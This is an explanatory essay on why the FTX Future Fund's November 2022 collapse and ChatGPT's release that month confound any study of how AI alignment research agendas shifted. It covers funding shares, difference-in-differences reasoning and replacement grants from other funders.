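# Why ChatGPT's release confounds the FTX collapse as a natural experiment on alignment research

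## The two events of November 2022 and the question they raise

Alignment research is the work of designing AI systems that do what their users and developers intend. In 2022 the field was small and depended largely on a few philanthropic funders. One of these, the FTX Future Fund, stopped operating in November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. On 30 November the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that anyone could converse with. Comparing what alignment researchers worked on before and after that month therefore shows the combined effects of lost money and new evidence about AI.

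### From the fund's launch to ChatGPT

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019 and was the main donor to its philanthropic arm, the FTX Foundation. In late February 2022, the foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI, catastrophic biological risk and economic growth.

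The FTX Future Fund gave out money quickly. Its open call on 28 February gave applicants three weeks and drew more than 1,700 proposals, and the fund backed 69 of them. It also gave budgets to over a hundred outside "regrantors" to spend largely at their own discretion. By mid-June, according to the fund's own update (FTX Future Fund, 2022), it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million in total. Regrantors had chosen 60 of those 76, and many of their grants were small sums for individuals, including students spending a summer on AI safety.

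FTX collapsed in nine days. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) described the sequence in its complaint against Bankman-Fried. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, his trading firm, held a large position in FTT, a token tied to FTX. On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, then worth over $500 million, and FTX's customers began to withdraw their deposits. FTX stopped all withdrawals on 8 November. Binance signed a tentative agreement to buy FTX that day but backed out the next.

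The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their statement that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of the grants it had already committed. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, and Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022), both published on 11 November, also date the resignation to Thursday. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, dates it to Friday, probably by mistake. So grantees knew their money was in doubt a day before the bankruptcy, and anyone following the crypto news could have started worrying several days earlier.

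Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive on 11 November. His successor, John J. Ray III, told the court that he took over in the early hours of that morning and that his first official act was to authorise the bankruptcy filings (Ray, 2022, *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*). The filings covered FTX and roughly a hundred affiliated companies.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November, when OpenAI released it as a free research preview (*Introducing ChatGPT*, 2022). OpenAI had started from a model that finished training early in 2022 and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model is then trained further to give answers that the second scores highly. The technique was already publicly known by November 2022,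 since OpenAI had used it on an earlier system, InstructGPT, but far more people could now try the result.

### FTX's share of the field's money

The funders' public grant databases allow a rough estimate of philanthropic spending in 2022 on AI safety, the field of preventing harm from AI, which includes alignment research.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2022 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $73 million | 62% |
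| FTX Future Fund (February to August) | about $32 million | 27% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $7 million | 6% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $5 million | 4% |
| Total | about $117 million | |

Open Philanthropy mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune with Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes small grants, typically around $23,000, often to individuals.

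The 27 percent figure is uncertain in both directions. It may be too high because the $32 million counts grants the fund announced, and some of that money may never have reached the grantees. Using the $20 million the fund itself reported for AI in June lowers the share to 19 percent. The figure may also be too low because the Future Fund's amount covers about five months, while the other three cover a year. Had the fund kept up its pace until December, it would have given about $64 million, or 43 percent of a larger total. This is only an extrapolation, but researchers plan around grants they expect as well as grants they hold, so the larger number may be closer to what they lost.

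The table also leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams. A rough model based on team sizes and salaries gives an estimate of $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture combined, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Including the $32 million lowers FTX's share to about 21 percent. The table omits academic grants and individual donors too, though both were probably small compared with the large funds.

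*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter item relaying New York Times reporting, states that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million went to Anthropic, a company that builds language models and studies their safety. The item also reports that the Future Fund earmarked $30 million for AI safety, which fits the estimate in the table. Including the Anthropic money would make FTX by far the largest source of funds in the field, but it does not belong in this comparison. It was an investment in a company much of whose work is building AI models. Anthropic had also already received the money, whereas a researcher on a Future Fund grant might be waiting for the next instalment.

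Estimates of the Future Fund's overall total also vary. EA Forum's *Future Fund* page gives about $100 million in grants over the fund's lifetime, less than the $132 million the fund reported in June, and Kahn writes of $160 million in pledges. Some of the difference presumably comes from mixing payments, commitments and investments. The distinction matters for a study of research agendas because a researcher who had received a full grant was in a different position from one who had only been promised money.

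In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) counted about 300 full-time technical researchers and another 100 people in non-technical work such as policy. He noted that the figure in general use until then was about 100 in total. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* later reworked his counts and gives a mean of 267 for technical work, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 110 to 552. Nobody knew the size of the field to within a factor of two. Even the high estimate is a small population for a statistical study, and only some of those people depended on FTX.

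### Agendas, and two ways a field's agendas can change

A researcher's agenda is the problem they work on and the method they use, as seen in their papers, posts, grant applications or job descriptions. Two broad kinds of agenda matter most here, because lost funding and new evidence might have moved researchers between them.

Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI built with current machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. It includes RLHF and Elicit, a research assistant that Ought built on language models and for which a Future Fund regrantor approved $5 million. Ought wanted to find out whether people can supervise the steps a system takes to reach an answer, which may remain possible when the answer itself is too hard to check.

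Agent foundations is theoretical work on agency, decision-making and goals that does not depend on today's models. For example, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have studied how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. That problem stays the same however capable language models are.

Real projects can be hard to sort into these two kinds. The Future Fund gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for what it described as alignment theory research. That one-line description sounds closer to agent foundations than to Elicit, but it would also fit theoretical work on the learning methods behind current models. A study that classifies research agendas from short grant descriptions will misplace some projects.

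A field's mix of agendas can change through switching, where existing researchers move to another topic, or through entry, where newcomers arrive with different interests. In a hypothetical field of 300 researchers, 100 work on agent foundations. If 60 people join over the next year, all in prosaic alignment, the share working on agent foundations drops from 33 to 28 percent without anyone switching. Confusing the two was a real risk in 2022 because the number of technical researchers had, according to McAleese, been growing exponentially for several years. Either event could also have affected entry. Kahn, writing four days after the bankruptcy, feared that safety research would lose both money and talented students, while ChatGPT could have drawn newcomers in.

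### Why the collapse looked like a natural experiment

The cleanest way to find out whether money shapes what scientists study would be to take grants away from researchers at random and watch what they do, but no funder would agree to this. Social scientists instead look for a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes conditions for some people and not others, roughly as random assignment would. The standard example is the US draft lottery of the Vietnam War, which selected young men for service by date of birth. Birth dates have little to do with a man's prospects, so economists could compare the later earnings of men with high and low draft numbers and attribute much of the difference to military service.

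The FTX collapse has some of the same features. It was sudden, and most researchers had too little time between the CoinDesk article and the bankruptcy to adjust their plans. It was also large on any of the estimates above. Its cause lay outside alignment research and was unrelated to how well Levine's mathematics or Ought's software was going. The SEC accused Bankman-Fried of diverting customers' deposits to Alameda for years, and Ray told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls.

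This last feature is the most valuable, because funding cuts usually depend on the research. Suppose a funder stops paying for agent foundations because it has come to think the approach is failing, and some of its grantees then move to other topics. They may have moved because the grants ended or because they had reached the same conclusion, and the timing would look the same in both cases. Statisticians call this confounding, where two causes vary together and their effects are mixed in the data. FTX cut off its grantees in prosaic alignment and agent foundations together, for reasons that reflected no judgement of either, so this source of confounding was absent.

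The collapse also affected some researchers more than others. A researcher's exposure to an event is how strongly it affected them, and one way to measure exposure to the collapse is the share of their income that came from FTX. Someone who lived entirely on a Future Fund grant had high exposure. A university professor with a salary and no FTX money had little, though perhaps not zero, since other funders faced more demand for their grants and the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) raised its bar for funding at the end of 2022. An analyst can compare researchers with different levels of exposure, but exposure was not random, because the fund and its regrantors chose whom to support.

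If nothing else had happened that winter, an analyst could have compared exposed and unexposed researchers through 2023 and cautiously attributed the difference to a funding shock, a sudden and unexpected change in the money available to researchers. But ChatGPT's release brought an evidence shock, a sudden change in what researchers know about AI systems, before most grantees could have finished reacting to the FTX collapse. OpenAI's announcement included examples of what researchers could learn. When asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT's answer treated the visit as real and described how excited he was, while ChatGPT's answer pointed out that Columbus died in 1506. OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. A researcher could take such results as a sign that prosaic methods were working, or as a reason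 to study their failures before the systems got stronger. Both interpretations make current models a more attractive subject.

A hypothetical researcher is living on a Future Fund grant in October 2022 and writing about the theory of goals. By March 2023 she is testing language models at a company. Perhaps the FTX collapse left her needing a salary, and the company was hiring people to test models. Perhaps she tried ChatGPT and decided that systems like it would pose the first serious problems, in which case she might have moved even if her grant had been safe. Or perhaps she moved only because both things happened. Her list of publications would look the same in each case, and if there were many researchers like her, so would a chart of the whole field. A study would first have to establish whether research agendas changed after November 2022 by more than they were already changing.

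The answer matters to funders. If people changed problems because they lost funding, another donor could have kept them on their old ones by taking over the grants. If they changed because of what they had learned about AI, that donor would have been offering to pay for work they no longer thought worth doing.

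## Why the dates alone cannot separate the two influences

The hypothetical grantee who left the theory of goals for model testing may also have been drifting towards prosaic work before either event. A simple equation keeps this possibility apart from the effects of money and evidence. Let her agenda be the percentage of her projects that are prosaic. Between October 2022 and October 2023 that percentage changes by

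```
change = t + f × F + e × C + i × F × C + other
```

The common trend t is the change that everyone would have made without either event. F is the researcher's exposure to FTX, from 0 for someone with no FTX money to 1 for someone who lived on it entirely, and C is her exposure to ChatGPT on the same scale. The funding effect f is how many percentage points losing all her income would have moved her if ChatGPT had not been released. The evidence effect e is how many points ChatGPT would have moved her if FTX had survived. The interaction i measures the part of the change that appears only when both causes are present, since F × C is above zero only for people whom both events reached. "Other" covers whatever was particular to her, such as a new supervisor.

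A field-wide before-and-after comparison averages this equation over all researchers. If the particular circumstances cancel out, what remains is

```
average change = t + f × (average F) + e × (average C) + i × (average F × C)
```

Even an analyst who knew everyone's exposure exactly would have only one equation for the four unknowns t, f, e and i. Data on more researchers would make the left-hand side more precise but would not add another equation.

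Methodologists have warned for decades against studying a single group before and after a treatment. Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* presents this design as a "bad example", and the first weakness it lists is history, meaning other events that happen between the two measurements. Its illustration is a 1940 study in which students read Nazi propaganda and Collier measured their attitudes. France fell while the students were reading, and Campbell and Stanley think this is a more likely cause of the change in attitudes than the propaganda. (They acknowledge in a footnote that Collier's real design was better than a bare before-and-after comparison.) They add that for history to be a plausible rival explanation, the event should have reached most of the group, for instance as a widely reported news story, a condition that ChatGPT's release easily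 meets.

Two more of Campbell and Stanley's warnings apply to research agendas. People who drop out between measurements can change a group's average without anyone changing their mind. If 10 of the 50 agent foundations researchers in a field of 100 lose their grants and leave, the prosaic share rises from 50 to 56 percent. The standard used to classify projects can also change. Someone reading project descriptions in late 2023 may classify as prosaic a project they would have called theory a year earlier. For essays, Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the early and late ones together and grading them without knowing which came first. The same would work for grant descriptions, at least for those that don't reveal their date by mentioning ChatGPT.

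### One rise, three explanations

In a hypothetical field, 50 percent of projects are prosaic in October 2022 and 70 percent are a year later, with the rest in agent foundations. FTX paid for 30 percent of the projects and had no part in the others, and half of each group was prosaic at the start. ChatGPT reached everyone equally, so C is 1 throughout. The numbers in the table are also hypothetical, and each column accounts for the full rise of 20 percentage points.

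| | Mostly funding | Mostly evidence | Large interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common trend | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Funding effect | 12 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Evidence effect | 6 points | 15 points | 6 points |
| Interaction | 0 points | 0 points | 9 points |
| Total rise | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Prosaic share if FTX had survived | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Prosaic share without ChatGPT | 64% | 55% | 55% |

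The last two rows matter most to a donor. Taking over every FTX grant would have held the prosaic share down to 58 percent if the rise was mostly due to funding, but to 67 percent, only 3 points below the actual share, if it was mostly due to evidence.

The effect in the interaction column could arise if losing a grant forced researchers to choose a topic again and ChatGPT changed which topic they chose. Most of the change in topics would then depend on both events, because many of these researchers would have continued their planned work without the collapse, and would have looked for another grant for it without ChatGPT.

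In that case, the question of what percentage of the change was due to money has no good answer. The rise would have been 12 points smaller without the collapse and 15 points smaller without ChatGPT. Those figures add up to 27, although the two events together produced only 18 of the 20 points, because both figures include the 9 interaction points. An analyst can report what would have happened without each event, but any rule for dividing those 9 points between them is a convention.

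The interaction can also be negative. A researcher can leave agent foundations only once, so if either event would have been enough to make her leave, the second has no further effect. A funding effect of 12 points, an evidence effect of 15, an interaction of minus 9 and a trend of 2 also add up to 20 points. The collapse alone would have moved the field by 12 points, but replacing the lost grants would have reversed only 3, because most of the grantees who left would have done so after ChatGPT anyway.

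Either event could have pushed researchers towards prosaic work, so the direction of the change does not help to choose between these explanations. Direction would be informative only if the two causes pushed opposite ways. This is conceivable, since lost funding might have pushed some people towards theory, which requires little beyond a salary, whereas prosaic experiments can require a computing budget. A rise in prosaic work would then show that evidence and the existing trend had outweighed the loss of money, but not by how much. Even to conclude that, an analyst would need independent grounds for believing that the two causes opposed each other.

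### Nineteen days

FTX filed for bankruptcy nineteen days before ChatGPT came out, but the order of the two events can't separate their influences, because a researcher's agenda is recorded only when she posts, applies or publishes. She first takes some time to decide, and more time passes between her decision and the first record of it, a delay called the response lag.

Suppose the first sign of a new agenda is a post dated 15 January 2023, 65 days after FTX's bankruptcy and 46 days after ChatGPT's release. To tell which event prompted the post, an analyst would have to know how long researchers usually take to respond to such an event, to within nineteen days, and the delay would have to be similar for everyone. If every researcher took exactly 90 days, changes would cluster on 9 February and 28 February and the two influences could be told apart, but the clusters would merge if some researchers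 took two weeks and others six months.

Because these delays vary, the gap between FTX's bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release separates the two influences only when a researcher's whole delay is shorter than the gap. A theorist who applied on 20 November for a job testing models, for example, was not reacting to ChatGPT. Counting from the CoinDesk article of 2 November instead of the bankruptcy lengthens the gap to 28 days, which is still short for a change of research topic. Dated records are needed to establish how long researchers took.

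Even a record showing that the theorist started to move between the FTX collapse and ChatGPT's release doesn't show that she would have stayed in theory if her grant had continued. She might have applied for the same job in December after trying ChatGPT. People who can change course in under three weeks may also be unusual. They might be the ones with no savings, and then studying them would overstate how strongly everyone else reacted to losing money.

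### What differences in exposure can recover

An analyst can also compare groups that differed in their exposure to the collapse. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed equally without the collapse.

If ChatGPT reached everyone equally, so that C is 1 for each researcher, the original equation becomes

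```
change = (t + e) + (f + i) × F + other
```

A study can now estimate two quantities instead of one. The change among researchers with no FTX money gives t + e, and the additional change among those who depended on it gives f + i. In the invented field, the "mostly funding" explanation implies that the prosaic share rose by 48 points among FTX-funded projects and by 8 points among the rest. "Mostly evidence" implies rises of 27 and 17 points, respectively. These patterns differ enough that a study with good data on exposure could tell the two explanations apart.

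Comparing the groups could not distinguish "mostly funding" from "large interaction", because both imply rises of 48 and 8 points, a gap of 40. Under "mostly funding", all 40 points come from losing money. Under "large interaction", 10 come from losing money and 30 from losing it just as ChatGPT appeared. A donor deciding whether to replace the grants in 2023 may not care which is right, because ChatGPT existed by then and the combined figure applies. The difference matters a great deal to anyone using the episode to predict the effect of a funding cut in a year without a release like ChatGPT's, since that effect would be 40 points under "mostly funding" and 10 under "large interaction".

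The evidence effect is even harder to find. Researchers without FTX money moved by 8 points, but those points could be 2 of trend and 6 of evidence, or all trend, or all evidence. Campbell and Stanley write that a control group deals with history insofar as general events that would change the treated group would also change the control group. Subtracting one group from the other then removes the effect of the shared event. A study of the funding effect needs this, but in a study of the evidence effect, the subtraction removes the effect being measured. That effect could be recovered only from differences in how strongly ChatGPT affected people, and those differences would have to reflect more than who had FTX money.

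The example so far assumes that ChatGPT had the same effect on FTX grantees as on everyone else. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) shows what happens when such an assumption fails. In its example, four groups are observed over two periods. One receives no treatment, one only treatment A, one only treatment B, and one both. A standard regression estimates the effect of A by averaging two comparisons, A alone against no treatment and both treatments against B alone. With parallel trends, the first comparison gives the correct effect of A, but the second does so only if B affects the two groups being compared equally. Otherwise the difference in B's effects contaminates the estimate of A's.

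Let A be the loss of FTX money and B the release of ChatGPT. By December 2022 there was hardly anyone left in the groups without B, so the comparison open to contamination is the only one available:

```
gap between groups = effect of the collapse on grantees, given ChatGPT
                   + (effect of ChatGPT on grantees − its effect on others)
```

ChatGPT could easily have affected grantees and everyone else unequally. Many Future Fund grantees were individuals with small, short grants, and they may have found it easier to act on what they had learned than a professor with students halfway through their theses. If ChatGPT moved grantees by 16 points and everyone else by 6, it accounts for 10 points of the 40-point gap, and the collapse accounts for the other 30.

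De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille point out that adding an interaction term to the regression removes the contamination when all four groups exist and there are only two periods. For more general cases, they recommend a stricter comparison, in which the groups where only treatment A changes are compared only with groups that started with the same treatments and had no change in any of them. FTX grantees and other researchers allow this comparison from 11 to 29 November 2022, but not from 30 November, when exposure to ChatGPT changed for everyone. Waiting for slower effects to appear does not help. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains that when effects can build up over time, the only valid controls are units whose treatments have not changed since the first period. The best available estimator therefore works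 only within the nineteen-day window, when few agendas could have changed.

### When policies arrive together

Public health researchers have the same difficulty with laws. A government that reforms its welfare system, for example, usually changes several programmes at once. *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate* (Matthay, Hagan and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest case. If places that adopt an effective policy A usually also adopt a useless policy B, a study of B that ignores A will make B look effective. A study that adjusts for A may have too few places with only one of the policies to estimate B's effect.

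Matthay and colleagues measured how common it is for policies to be adopted together, using 13 databases covering 502 policies, from tobacco control to family leave. For 65 percent of the policies, the other policies in the same database explained over 90 percent of the variation in where and when governments had adopted them. To measure how much this overlap reduces precision, they simulated health outcomes on which the policy of interest had no effect. They estimated its effect first with the real pattern of adoption, then with the policies shuffled across places and dates so that they no longer arrived together. The variance of the estimates was larger with the real pattern, by a median factor of 57. Since variance normally falls in inverse proportion to the number of observations, a study would need about 57 times as much data to make up for it.

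That factor does not carry over directly to alignment research, because it comes from adjusting for every other policy in a database, sometimes more than a hundred, whereas November 2022 involves two events. In another way, the public health researchers had an easier task, because the laws they studied took effect in different states, counties and cities at different times, while ChatGPT came out everywhere on one day. Even with that variation, *Strengthening tobacco control research* describes the evidence on how tobacco policies interact as very limited and mixed.

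Matthay and colleagues recommend checking how much independent variation exists before estimating anything, and changing the research question if there is too little. One option is to look for an outcome that only one of the policies could affect. They cite a study of the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit for low-income workers that is mostly paid between February and April. Other benefits do not follow that calendar, so the researchers could look for changes in health in those months. FTX grants might allow a similar test if they had instalments due on different dates. A theorist expecting money in December 2022 and one expecting it in June 2023 would have seen ChatGPT released at the same time but run short of money at different times. The test would be weaker than the tax credit study, however, because both theorists would have known since November that the money was unlikely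 to come.

Another option is to estimate only the combined effect of the policies. The companion paper *What to Do When Everything Happens at Once* includes this among its seven approaches, and reports that only 17 of 55 studies of social policies had checked for other policies introduced at the same time. In the invented field, the combined effect is 18 points, provided that the trend really was 2. This estimate is informative about how the field changed that winter, but it is of little use to a donor, who can replace lost grants but has no control over ChatGPT's release. Evidence for Action's *Evaluating the health effects of co-occurring social policies*, a summary by the researchers behind both papers, warns that a study may measure a combined effect and present it as the effect of one policy.

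### Can the data at least set limits?

A range for funding's effect could be useful even if the data cannot give an exact figure, such as 12 points of the rise. But any such range, say 5 to 15 points, depends on assumptions that the before-and-after data cannot check.

An analyst who knows only the field-wide rise of 20 points has to assume a trend, perhaps by extending the growth of earlier years. If the trend is 2 points and neither event nor their interaction reduced prosaic work, the funding effect and the evidence effect could each be anywhere from 0 to 18 points. That range is too wide to rule out any view that anyone is likely to hold. If the interaction could be negative, either effect could exceed 18 points.

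Counting projects is more informative. FTX-funded agent foundations projects made up 15 percent of the invented field. Even if all of them became prosaic, they would add only 15 points to the prosaic share, so at least 5 of the 20 points came from projects without FTX money. If FTX had funded 10 percent of the field instead of 30, the same argument would show that the collapse explained at most 5 points, which would rule out the "mostly funding" explanation. The argument is attractive because it is stronger when fewer people depended on FTX, and in the real field they may well have been a minority.

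The limit of 15 points assumes that the same projects exist at both dates, and that FTX-funded projects would not have become less prosaic if the grants had continued. Above all, it assumes no spillover, meaning no effect of the collapse on people whom the analyst counts as unexposed. That looks doubtful, given the Long-Term Future Fund's higher bar for grants. A theorist who had never received FTX money could have failed to get a grant because of the collapse, and her move to a company would then be attributed to evidence or trend. The limit applies to the direct effect on grantees and may be too low for the collapse as a whole.

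de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille derive another kind of limit by assuming that no treatment's effect exceeds a certain size in any group or period, and then calculating the largest error an estimate could contain. A simplified version works for the invented gap of 40 points. Suppose ChatGPT pushed nobody away from prosaic work and moved neither group by more than 10 points. Its effects on grantees and on others can then differ by at most 10 in either direction, so the collapse moved grantees by between 30 and 50 points. If ChatGPT could have moved a group by as much as 40 points, the range runs from 0 to 80 and includes the possibility that the collapse did nothing. The result depends almost entirely on the cap, so an analyst should choose and defend it before looking at the data.

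Adding a measure of ChatGPT exposure to the regression would not necessarily improve the estimate. One example comes from a re-examination of a study of two American daycare regulations, one on the schooling of directors and one on the ratio of staff to children. When the regression included both regulations, the largest possible error in the estimated effect of the schooling rule was almost five times as large as when it included the schooling rule alone.

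None of these limits narrows the interaction. If the evidence effects are equal, the invented gap of 40 points determines only the sum of the effect of lost money on its own (f) and the interaction (i). If neither term is negative, f could be anything from 0 to 40 points. To narrow that range, an analyst would need data on researchers who lost similar funding when nothing like ChatGPT had just appeared.

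## What each event changed besides money or evidence

The FTX collapse did more than cut income, and ChatGPT's release did more than provide new evidence, so an equation with one funding effect and one evidence effect leaves out part of what each event changed. After the collapse, money from other funders became harder to get, even for people who had never held an FTX grant. The collapse also damaged trust in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and that supplied alignment research with much of its money and many of its people. ChatGPT brought attention, jobs and donors as well as evidence, and alignment researchers already had some of that evidence.

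### Researchers without FTX grants

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but the collapse changed its grantmaking within days. In November 2022 it paused most new commitments in its longtermist programmes, which aim to improve humanity's long-run future and include its work on AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, said that without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy would have many more projects to choose between and would have to fund a smaller percentage of them. It made exceptions for urgent requests that looked very strong and for money core grantees needed to avoid serious disruption. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records a $625,000 grant in December, when the pause was still in force or just ending.

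The pause ended around the turn of the year, and a higher bar for grants replaced it. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders, and worked out which ones they could afford if the money had to last for decades. About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own grants, by value, would have cleared the new bar, and another 30 percent would have qualified under some conditions. Karnofsky's best estimate of the share that would qualify was 55 percent. He still expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

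A study would count a theorist who lived on Open Philanthropy grants in 2022 as unexposed to the FTX collapse, even though her next application would have faced a pause in grantmaking and then a higher bar, one that would have excluded nearly half of the earlier grants by value. The pause also covered almost all of the time between the bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release, the only weeks when lost funding could have affected research without ChatGPT also affecting it. Staff finished setting the new bar after ChatGPT came out, so their ranking of AI projects may reflect what they thought of it.

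Spillover of this kind makes the collapse's effect look smaller than it was. In the "mostly funding" example, the prosaic share rose by 48 points among FTX-funded projects and by 8 among the rest. Suppose higher bars at other funders caused 3 of those 8 points. Subtracting the second rise from the first would then imply an effect of 40 points on grantees and 12 on the whole field, when the true effects are 43 and 15.

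The collapse was only one reason for the higher bar. Open Philanthropy's capital had already fallen over the previous year along with technology shares. Meta lost more than two-thirds of its market value between January and early November 2022. Karnofsky cautioned that Meta made up less of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's portfolio than people assumed, and that public estimates of their wealth left out money already in foundations. A machine-written Longterm Wiki summary of Open Philanthropy's 2023 review reports a 50 percent fall in assets followed by a recovery, but such a summary is weak support for so large a figure. Karnofsky also cited the growth of the longtermist community, which meant more applicants. So the bar would probably have risen somewhat even if FTX had survived, and a study that attributes the whole rise to the collapse would overstate its effect.

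Open Philanthropy's budget did not shrink when the bar for funding rose. Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it recommended more grants by value in 2022 than in any earlier year, and Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, puts annual giving across all causes at over $750 million. An individual applicant could face worse odds even as the total grew, because more projects were also seeking money.

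Smaller sources of money also became less dependable. On 6 December, someone asked on the EA Forum why the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community projects, seemed to have stopped making grants and paying out those it had approved. EA Funds, the platform that hosts the Long-Term Future Fund, had averaged 36 percent more donors in December than in November over the previous five years, but in 2022 the increase was 6 percent. Direct donations made up about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's income that year, so distrust among donors could affect alignment researchers who relied on the fund, even though it had nothing to do with FTX.

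The loss of a large funder can change which questions seem worth asking. *What Rethink Priorities General Longtermism Team Did in 2022* describes a team that had been studying "megaprojects", projects able to absorb very large sums. After the crash, megaprojects seemed less relevant to the team, and it thought new research questions might have become especially important. A team can reach that conclusion without losing any of its own income, because research on how to spend large sums is less useful when the money is gone. The megaprojects work was not alignment research, but an alignment agenda that relied on someone eventually paying for a large computing cluster might have lost its appeal in the same way.

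### Did other donors replace the lost grants?

In November, Open Philanthropy also published *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. People working on AI risk, biosecurity or community building could apply, including those who had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside for creditors or depositors. Open Philanthropy planned to judge these applicants by the same standard as its other longtermist applicants, with some allowance for the value of stability, and warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction.

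One applicant reported that the form asked for people's old Future Fund proposals and told them not to write anything new. Anyone funded on those terms received money for a plan that predated both the collapse and ChatGPT, so the application would be poor evidence that the researcher still preferred that plan.

The call also made the collapse less like a natural experiment, because Open Philanthropy chose among the grantees partly on the merits of their research. If it preferred prosaic projects, theorists would be overrepresented among those still without money in spring 2023, and their later moves would partly reflect Open Philanthropy's opinion of theory. An analyst can avoid this by measuring exposure as of 11 November and ignoring who received replacement funding later. This estimates the effect of losing an FTX grant when some people could replace it, which is likely to be smaller than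 the effect of losing the income permanently.

A count of replacement grants would have to include more than Open Philanthropy's AI category, because its review of 2022 lists the programme for FTX grantees under effective altruism community growth. Some money for alignment researchers may appear there. Other help was smaller and faster. By 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy, Nonlinear, which supports AI safety projects, was offering Future Fund grantees bridge funding of under $10,000 from its own staff and other individual donors. On 21 November someone announced a job-matching service for the same grantees, which could have changed their research agendas by finding them employers with different ones.

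Two larger grants look like replacements for specific FTX money. One went to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment techniques that could suit current machine learning systems and still work in much more capable ones. ARC had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. In ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022), the organisation explained that it would set the money aside, because it believed that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It had not spent most of the grant, and it had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". (In 2024 ARC returned the grant, less legal and administrative expenses.)

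Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* lists a $1.25 million grant, which Open Philanthropy had recommended. The matching sum and month suggest that this grant replaced the FTX money, but neither Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, nor Open Philanthropy mentions FTX in describing it. Both call it general support over two years, following an earlier grant in March. Open Philanthropy had also awarded $1.25 million to the careers charity 80,000 Hours in May, so the sum is not distinctive. If Open Philanthropy would have given ARC nothing that November had FTX survived, the grant made up the whole loss, but if a renewal was due anyway, ARC still ended up $1.25 million poorer.

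The evidence is weaker for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which does technical research and helps to build the field. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5.16 million in November, also without mentioning FTX. Nover's *Hard Numbers* puts FTX's 2022 payments to CAIS at $6.5 million, so the sums don't match. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), CAIS received the money between May and September 2022, and FTX's new managers were still asking for an account of it in October 2023. CAIS may therefore have had both sums at once, though it could hardly count on keeping FTX's money. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS a further $1.43 million for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, again with no stated connection to FTX.

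Both November grants were also awarded in the month when the pause began. Open Philanthropy may have approved them before FTX failed, in which case it can't have intended them as replacements, or it may have used the exception for core grantees. The month of the award doesn't show which. The dates when staff first proposed the grants, and the amounts they proposed, would be much better evidence.

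For a study of agendas, whether salaries continued matters more than intentions. ARC's staff may have had high exposure to FTX on paper but almost no interruption in pay. If they kept their agendas, we would learn little about what happens to researchers who lose their income. Individuals with a few months of savings and no relationship with Open Philanthropy would be better subjects, but they are harder to find in a database of large grants.

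### Damage to trust

Bankman-Fried had been one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism, and Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development* described his downfall as a blow to the movement's reputation. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reported the reactions of 1,312 people in the movement in December 2022. On average, their satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. Thirty-one percent had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38 percent were less likely to associate themselves with it publicly. Only 25 percent said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles.

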